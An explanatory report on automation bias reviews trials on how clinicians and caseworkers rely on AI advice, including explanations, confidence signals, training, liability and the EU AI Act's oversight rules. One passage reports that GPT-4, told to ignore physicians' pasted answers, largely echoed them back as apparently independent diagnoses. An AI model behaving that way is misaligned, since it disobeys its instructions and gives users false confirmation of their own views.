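*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments described in the Columbia University article mentioned earlier, in which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. The researchers tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public on 12 images each. The public had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole, while the physicians had to name the skin disease. Some participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered their decision with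 it hidden.

After the second decision, the order made no significant difference to accuracy. The estimated difference was half a percentage point among the public. Among the physicians it was two points, with a confidence interval of about seven points either side.

The evidence of greater deference comes from another measure, in which Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among the public, showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the share rose most, by 19 percentage points, in those who also saw an explanation written by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

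This measure can't distinguish physicians who deferred to the AI from those who didn't know the diagnosis. Without the AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and each physician saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. A physician with that accuracy who ignored the AI completely would have about a 74% chance of getting all of those images wrong, and would then probably count as deferential. Lack of knowledge should affect both orders equally, so the 19-point increase may still be real. But Xu and colleagues regard their results as clear evidence for having clinicians answer first, and that conclusion is too firm given that final accuracy was the same in both orders.

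The physicians' low starting accuracy also weakens the study's finding that wrong advice barely affected them, because people who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. The AI raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis to about 33%, although it was right about 79% of the time. On this task, the physicians lost far more accuracy by not using right advice than by following wrong advice.

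Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, also compared two orders of work. They wanted to improve on the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 had hardly raised physicians' scores. They instructed GPT-4 to point out where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and to criticise each one. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other answered before seeing it, using conventional resources such as PubMed.

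Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 85% when they saw the AI's output first and 82% when they saw it second. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score most likely to affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16 points.

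The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the physicians' unaided score, so deferring to it more would usually have improved their scores. Because the researchers planted no errors, the result provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong. Among the physicians who answered first, after they consulted the AI, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

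When physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI unexpectedly tended to repeat them, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician might take such agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the physician's own answers. A system that asks for the user's answer first should keep that answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

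Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI went first. The 57-second difference could be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who had not followed the procedure. An extra 57 seconds is a modest delay for a physician spending ten minutes on a case, but it would have added nearly a fifth to the Polish counsellors' interviews, which lasted just over five minutes.

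People may also become attached to an answer once they have given it. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) calls this self-anchoring and identifies it as a cause of under-reliance among clinicians. Küper and colleagues studied dermatologists who rated every image before seeing the AI's rating. These dermatologists adopted correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they needed it.

The case for asking staff to answer before they see the AI's answer is therefore weaker than its popularity suggests, at least as a way to improve decisions. It is still useful for measuring over-reliance, and an agency could require it in a random sample of cases to avoid slowing every case.

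### Explanations of the AI's answer

An explanation should help people reject wrong advice by exposing the faulty reasoning behind it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. Each clinician read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, all with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

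The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw predictions from an ordinary AI model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for another three. A random half of the clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model: change from baseline | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
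| Biased model: change from baseline | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model. The confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible but a full recovery is not.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images showed the biased model using irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. To benefit from the images, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was irrelevant and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Radiologists might have found this easier than the hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician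 assistants who took part. The participants also completed the study online, where they may have paid less attention than on a ward.

Later researchers have found that images of this kind add little accuracy. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but only to 88.5% with the explanation, which was not a significant gain. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they covered (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias.

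Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in the experiment with the public. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed after they saw the AI's advice.

| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
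| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The forms of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. In every row, the loss from wrong advice is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain from right advice. The explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them noticeably better at choosing when to follow it. Because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images, written explanations still produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer and confidence alone.

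One of the written explanations shows how this happened. The AI had wrongly classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. The explanation cited a standard warning sign, that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole was somewhat irregular, so a person without medical training could confirm the observation from the image and accept the wrong conclusion.

Among the physicians, written explanations appeared to improve accuracy less than the answer alone did, though the difference could be due to chance. But the explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 without any AI. This could help an organisation that asks for a second opinion whenever a clinician is unsure.

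Some studies report more favourable results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, found an improvement in diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a study of a related system by its developers, found that explanations made dermatologists trust the system more and feel surer of their own diagnoses. Greater trust helps only if it rises more for right answers than for wrong ones. In the chatbot study described earlier, citations made physicians more willing to accept right advice but also far less able to resist wrong advice.

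Explanations may be more useful to officials than these results suggest, because officials often have other evidence to compare them with. A statement that a fraud score is high because of two undeclared bank accounts gives a caseworker something specific to check, which a heatmap rarely does. It is reasonable to expect this benefit, but none of these trials tested explanations that cite specific facts.

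### Showing how likely the answer is to be wrong

An AI system can also show users how far to rely on each answer. The simplest measure is its overall accuracy, but this is the same for every case, so it cannot help users decide which answers to doubt. A confidence score varies by case and reflects the model's certainty. A third option is to show how often the AI has been right about similar cases.

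Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared all three in a study of 272 members of the public. Participants read a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and predicted whether the person earned more than 80,000 dollars a year. They did ten practice cases and then 40 for a bonus. The AI was right 80% of the time.

The researchers calculated the AI's accuracy on similar cases by training a second model to predict the AI's mistakes. This model was a decision tree, which sorts people into groups through a series of simple questions. For each person, the screen showed how often the AI had been right about others in the same group, for example 82.5%.

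The scores in the table are the average share of correct decisions. The other columns show the odds that participants followed the AI (the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it), compared with the odds for participants who saw only its answer. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Information shown | Score | AI right | AI wrong, signal low | AI wrong, signal high |
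|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

"Low" and "high" mean below and above the AI's overall accuracy of 80%. Participants who saw only the overall accuracy did not do significantly better than those without an AI. The two signals that varied by case raised scores significantly, by about two correct decisions in 40. They also raised the average to slightly above the 80% that participants would have scored by always following the AI, a result that few of the arrangements in other experiments produced.

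The signals worked because participants responded to them. Compared with people who had no signal, participants followed the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong but its signal was low. But they also followed it more often when it was wrong and its signal was high. The researchers had selected the cases so that half of the AI's errors carried a misleadingly high signal. The signals would help more in a system with fewer such errors and could do harm in one with many.

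A buyer can test for this by checking the system's calibration. If the system is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. An agency can check this against records of past decisions if someone has established the right answer in those cases. The agency also needs those answers to show staff how accurate the system was on similar cases. A benefits agency that has only investigated claims with high fraud scores does not know how often the AI was right about the others.

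*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Gurney and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, applies these results to physicians. It concludes that showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures support this only in comparison with showing the confidence score, and that difference was not statistically significant. People were more likely to follow these errors when they saw accuracy on similar cases than when they saw only the answer. The confidence score did about as well overall and is easier to provide.

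Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn how useful the signals were. Caseworkers seldom get feedback that quickly. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues also tested a warning that appeared when the AI was uncertain, but it made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone.

### A traffic light from other AI models

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of signals. As in their earlier trial, physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. This trial had 72 physicians and used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. A randomly chosen group also received a nudge, a prompt that steers people's attention without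 restricting their choice.

The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings by averaging the judgments of three AI models from different families.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the nudge might recover roughly half of such a loss. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different chatbots and participants.

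The 7.6-point gain is an average across all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the average gain on those was about 15 points. But the green lights may also have encouraged physicians to accept correct advice, in which case less of the gain came from catching errors. The trial tested both parts of the nudge at once, though the result for overall accuracy in the income experiment suggests that the traffic light produced most of the effect.

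It is uncertain how well the traffic light would detect real mistakes. The researchers had inserted the errors, so another model could often detect them because they differed from the answer it would have given. Models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green for a wrong diagnosis. Physicians could also come to rely on the light as they had relied on the chatbot. A fair test would use errors that ChatGPT actually makes and count how many the three other models rate highly.

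If other models can reliably identify a bad recommendation, the system could respond to a red light by withholding the recommendation or sending the case to a second person. Xu and colleagues similarly propose requiring a second human opinion whenever the AI's suggestion substantially changes a clinician's first assessment. Either arrangement would concentrate the extra work on doubtful cases but miss errors that no signal detects.

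### The remedies compared

Signals that vary from case to case are the most promising, because they can help people choose which answers to doubt. Most of the other remedies mainly changed how much people relied on the AI overall. The table shows the evidence, with differences in percentage points. The figures for extra time are estimates from each design, except the difference Everett and colleagues measured.

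| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | Heart-sound trial, as described by Neely; Everett and colleagues | No benefit: 52% right, against 65% with the AI first, when the AI was always wrong | Not measured separately; overall scores similar in either order | 57 seconds per case, which could be chance |
| Cognitive forcing in general | Buçinca and colleagues | People followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64% | Right answers fell from about 72% to 67% (estimate) | 30 seconds per case for the delay; a click or an extra answer for the others |
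| Image explanations | Jabbour and colleagues | Loss of 9.1 points instead of 11.3, which could be chance | Gain of 4.4 points instead of 2.9 | Time to study a second image |
| Written explanations (public) | Xu and colleagues | Loss of 21.1 points instead of 14.6 | Gain of 13.4 points instead of 8.6 | Time to read a short text |
| Overall accuracy | Behzad and colleagues | No clear effect | People followed it slightly more often | Almost none |
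| Confidence score or accuracy on similar cases | Behzad and colleagues | People followed it less often if the signal was low, but more often if it was high | People followed it more often | A few seconds per case |
| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light | Qazi and colleagues | Part of a 7.6-point gain across all cases | Possibly part of the same gain | A few seconds per case, plus running three more models |

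## Training, workload and liability

Employers and, especially for doctors, the courts determine how much time staff have for each case and whether they are protected if they override the AI and turn out to be wrong. A better interface cannot change either of these. Training is usually easier to change than workload or liability.

### Learning about automation bias

The controlled evidence on awareness training comes from Skitka's second flight-simulator experiment. Students who learned about automation bias followed 43% of wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training. The lesson on automation bias explained how to prevent both kinds of error and told students to check every instruction. Another group was told to check but wasn't given the explanation, and followed 55%. The explanation therefore probably accounts for about 12 of the 21 percentage points.

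The lesson also included advice to watch the gauges when the aid was silent, but this made no difference to omission errors. Across all groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. When an aid is silent, nothing prompts people to remember the lesson, as a wrong instruction might.

The students began flying soon after the lesson, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last for months. Skitka reported only the two kinds of error, so the trained students may also have rejected more of the aid's correct instructions. Half of the sessions had a co-pilot who was also responsible for monitoring, and these pairs made as many errors as students working alone. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, but colleagues who countersign decisions usually have other work to do too.

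People may accept that automation bias exists without recognising it in themselves. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal modelling paper, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. When they used an AI, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of their errors. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) add in *Automation complacency* that the AI improved the clinicians' overall accuracy, and that they denied in interviews that it had misled them.

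### AI courses and practice with planted errors

The evidence for general AI courses is weaker. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Errors planted in the model's output still lowered their scores by about 14 points, so such a course does not eliminate automation bias.

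The trial cannot show that the course had no effect, because every participant had taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss, and if they would have lost 14, it had no effect. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning half of the physicians to take the course after the trial instead of before it. The West Point comparison by Kahn and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of training either, because the cadets differed from the other participants in much more than their training.

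A third approach is to let people practise with an AI that is sometimes wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis treatment, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also suggests a pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. The review did not test either measure.

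Two experiments designed for other purposes suggest that practice with feedback will not always be enough. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite feedback after every case. In Behzad and colleagues' income experiment, participants with similar feedback made fairly good use of signals that varied by case. Feedback may help mainly when the case contains some clue that the advice is wrong, but this is only a guess because neither experiment had a group without feedback.

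An agency that runs such exercises should include both correct and incorrect outputs and score staff on both. Otherwise it could teach them to distrust the AI in general. The scores would also be better evidence of real oversight than an attendance record, since *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes proof of training as a poor proxy for it.

### Holding people answerable for accuracy

Training may teach people how to check a system's output without giving them a reason to do it. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on whether accountability gives people that reason. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than students who were not.

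Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on pilots in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Airline pilots are also already accountable in their jobs, so an experimenter can't add much accountability.

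A later test, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. That is encouraging, although the four groups would have had only about 13 students each.

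In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), people used AI advice more appropriately when more money was at stake, and were better at discounting it when it was wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that weak incentives explain much of the automation bias in earlier experiments. Nine of its studies found automation bias, and many of these used online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that found none all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. But experts also know more, so the survey cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge.

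These results concern people who were accountable for accuracy, whereas Polish counsellors had to answer for disagreeing with the computer, which encourages deference. Staff may feel the same pressure without a formal rule. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) argues from four studies that people sometimes follow an algorithm's answer despite doubting it, because their workplace treats the algorithm as legitimate.

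### Time pressure and workload

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people defer more to automation. Researchers have long expected it to, because checking takes attention that a hurried person cannot spare. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study in which they depended on it less.

In one experiment, a ten-second countdown made pathologists rely on the AI more, but they did not abandon correct answers more often. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

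People in a hurry may drop whichever step takes the most effort, which would reconcile these findings. They may skip the AI if they have to consult it separately, but they are more likely to skip checking its answer when it is already on the screen, as it is for most caseworkers with a fraud score.

A ten-second countdown is also a poor model of a caseload. Suppose a caseworker has 48 claims to decide in an eight-hour day. Accepting the AI's score takes five minutes and checking it properly takes 25. However well trained or conscientious she is, she has time to check only 12 claims and must largely accept the scores on the other 36, even though she has the power to override the AI on all 48. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, her errors on those 36 would not count as automation bias.

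Janhonen and colleagues describe the same problem in hospitals. If no clinician could assess a recommendation in the time available, the system is in effect making the decision, even if the supplier sells it as decision support. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* concludes that public bodies should examine whether a task leaves room for scrutiny before relying on anyone to provide it. A buyer can do this by timing a few real checks and multiplying by the caseload.

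### Loss of skill

Someone who always works with an AI may gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this part of the irony of automation, in which automation leaves people least prepared for the rare and difficult cases that most need their skill.

The best-known clinical evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which Polish endoscopists' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI. If AI caused the drop, then in about six of every 100 patients the doctors missed a growth they would previously have found.

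There are good reasons to doubt that it was the only cause. The study was retrospective and covered four centres, as Zhou (2025) notes in a summary for the American College of Gastroenterology. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections:

- The patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor will find.
- The researchers did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the instrument. If doctors were working faster, they could have found less without losing any skill.
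- The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

The last objection is weaker than it looks, because advanced growths are uncommon and a study of this size could easily miss a real decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised caution about blaming AI alone. The study justifies monitoring how well staff work without the AI, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much skill they will lose.

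According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. An official needs much the same abilities to override a faulty AI recommendation. Working periodically without the AI would help officials keep these abilities and show the employer whether they were declining.

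### Mock juries and the cost of disagreeing

Even a skilled doctor with enough time may hesitate to override an AI if doing so makes a lawsuit harder to defend. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied this legal risk in a 2025 NEJM AI study, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two fictional malpractice cases (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

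The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% |
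| AI also found nothing, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but was much more likely to lose the case if the AI had caught what the radiologist missed. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that jurors in the lung cancer case also sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the cancer (78.7%) than when it had not.

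The error rate behind the 33% figure was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "nothing found" results that are wrong. If the AI clears 1,000 scans and 10 of them contain a bleed, the rate is 1%. Telling jurors this rate helped a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Bettelheim reports that error rates made jurors more lenient in general, but they would remove the penalty for disagreeing with the AI only if they helped a radiologist who overrode it much more than one who agreed with it.

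Bernstein thinks jurors tend to assume AI is always right. But some of the penalty for dismissing an alert may be reasonable, because ignoring a warning can be careless. How careless it is depends on the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's alerts that are false. If nearly all of a system's alerts are false, a radiologist who dismisses one has done nothing unusual, but jurors can't know that unless someone tells them.

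Fear of lawsuits gives radiologists an incentive to defer to AI. Suppose that an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist thinks are normal, and two of them do contain a bleed. If she overrides all 100 alerts, 98 patients avoid an unnecessary test, but she is unlikely to get any credit for that. The other two may sue, with the AI's alert as evidence. If she orders a test for everyone, she avoids that risk, but 98 patients are tested unnecessarily. More tests might be the right choice for something as dangerous as a brain bleed, but the fear of a lawsuit pushes her to order them whether or not they are worthwhile. Bernstein warns that this could lead to more defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves.

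Liability encourages doctors to accept an AI's false alarms much more than its wrong all-clears. A radiologist who sees something suspicious on a scan that the AI has cleared takes little legal risk by ordering another test.

### Doctors who override a treatment recommendation

The mock-jury study concerned missed findings, but other experiments have tested treatment decisions, where either following or rejecting the AI's advice can harm a patient. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four such scenarios. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where independent court-appointed experts usually have the most influence on whether a doctor is found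 negligent.

Their participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the ratings by the dose the doctor gave, so each row compares the same treatment with and without the AI's support.

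| Participants and dose given | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overrode the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| 1,202 US adults, non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians, standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| 248 German physicians, non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults, standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| 1,358 German adults, non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The article prints 60.07 for the German physicians' fourth-row rating, an obvious misprint for 6.07.)

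Doctors who overrode the AI received a lower rating in every row. The difference was statistically significant in both American rows, for German physicians only with the non-standard dose, and for German adults only with the standard dose. Americans rated doctors lower for overriding the AI even when the doctor gave standard treatment. But the differences are small, and every average is above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally found the override reasonable.

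Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care, and more freedom when it does not. Their study used one fictional case, and the German physicians worked at academic hospitals and may not resemble the experts whom courts appoint. Neither this experiment nor Bernstein's reproduces the competing witnesses and deliberation of a trial.

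Doctors may be able to reduce the risk by showing that they also read a scan before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up by Bernstein's group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors considered another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. 75% found fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Trials have found little evidence that reading first makes doctors more accurate, so a hospital could end up paying for a second reading mainly to make its doctors look careful to jurors.

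### The American Medical Association's proposal

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the proposal would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or supplier requires doctors to use a particular AI product, it would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

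The AMA's argument is strongest where a doctor could not have caught the mistake. An AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. A triage system might underrate a patient's urgency without the doctor knowing. Holding the doctor liable in these cases would not make anyone more careful, and it would give the company that could fix the system less reason to do so.

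Giving doctors the power to override software can shift liability onto them. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Suppliers value such a term as a defence in court, though buyers may regard it as a safeguard for patients.

There is also a case for keeping clinicians liable. They are often the only people who can compare the AI's output with the patient in front of them, and the accountability experiments suggest that people check more carefully when they must answer for accuracy. A broad shield could weaken that incentive. It could also leave an injured patient with nobody to sue if the licence protects the supplier too. The AMA's demands for insurance and hospital responsibility would partly solve this problem, but only if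 legislators adopted them together with the shield.

The AMA itself insists in its August 2026 framework that doctors remain central to patient care, as Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. A later issue brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. It is hard for doctors to claim the final say over a decision while accepting no responsibility for making it carelessly. Their liability would depend largely on what legislators meant by using a product "as intended". If the intended use includes checking the output against the patient's records, a doctor who never looked at them would remain liable.

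European law has moved some of the burden towards producers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, but member states must adopt a revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They will also be able to presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, though the company can rebut this presumption.

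### Public officials

The mock-jury percentages do not apply to benefits caseworkers. A claimant who loses a payment normally appeals or asks a court to review the decision, and the agency, not the caseworker, has to respond. The caseworker's personal risk is mainly disciplinary, such as a complaint, a poor appraisal or an awkward conversation with a supervisor.

Judicial review gives an individual caseworker little reason to spend another 20 minutes on a file, though in principle it should discourage deference to AI systems. In common-law countries, a court can set aside a decision if the official never exercised her own judgment, so accepting a score without thinking is legally risky for the agency. But few claimants go to court, the ruling may come years later, and the usual result is that the agency has to decide again.

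Her supervisor is a more immediate concern, and the doctor's dilemma does apply here. If she overrides a high fraud score and the claim proves fraudulent, the log shows that she decided to pay it. If she accepts a wrong score, the claimant suffers, but she can say that she followed the system. The Polish clerks and the Canadian judges and lawyers faced similar pressure, although neither case shows how much it changed their decisions. An agency can reduce the imbalance without new legislation by reviewing a random sample of accepted outputs as closely as it reviews overrides, and by judging staff on whether they checked the evidence.

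## What laws require of human oversight

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, names automation bias in its article on human oversight. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Data protection law addresses the problem indirectly, by setting conditions on decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

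### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices that contain AI and systems that public authorities use to decide who receives, keeps or must repay benefits. An agency cannot take a system out of this category by having a caseworker make the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, issued in May 2026, states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ..." (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

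The design of a high-risk system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table summarises the list and applies it to a benefits agency's fraud score. The list comes from the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
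|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the model handles irregular income badly, and notice if scores suddenly rise |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Know that a high score may colour her reading of the file |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 87 is a probability or a rank |
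| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Pay a claim despite a high score |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt | Stop all scoring when a data feed fails |

Point (c) can matter a great deal. If 87 is a rank out of 100, then 14 of every 100 claims rank 87 or higher. If 3% of claims are fraudulent, at least 11 of those 14 are honest. A caseworker who reads 87 as an 87% chance of fraud will treat most of those claimants as suspects.

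Point (b) requires only that people can remain aware of automation bias, and awareness does not guarantee that they will resist it. On a literal reading, the lesson on automation bias in Skitka's second experiment would satisfy point (b), although the students who took it still followed 43% of wrong instructions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes the errors of the 40 clinicians who read knee scans as a failure that the provision anticipates and cannot prevent. But Article 14(1) also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so a regulator could find a system inadequate if users know about automation bias and still miss most of the system's errors.

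*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the five points into questions for auditors. Those on automation bias cover whether the system offers alternatives instead of a single prediction, what it shows overseers about its confidence, and whether more than one person oversees each case. The questions are sensible, but a provider could give good answers to all of them without knowing whether users catch errors. In Skitka's study, for example, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone.

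The AI Act requires two people only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation may work better than having two people share a session, as Skitka's pairs did, but the second person will add little if she already knows the first agreed with the system.

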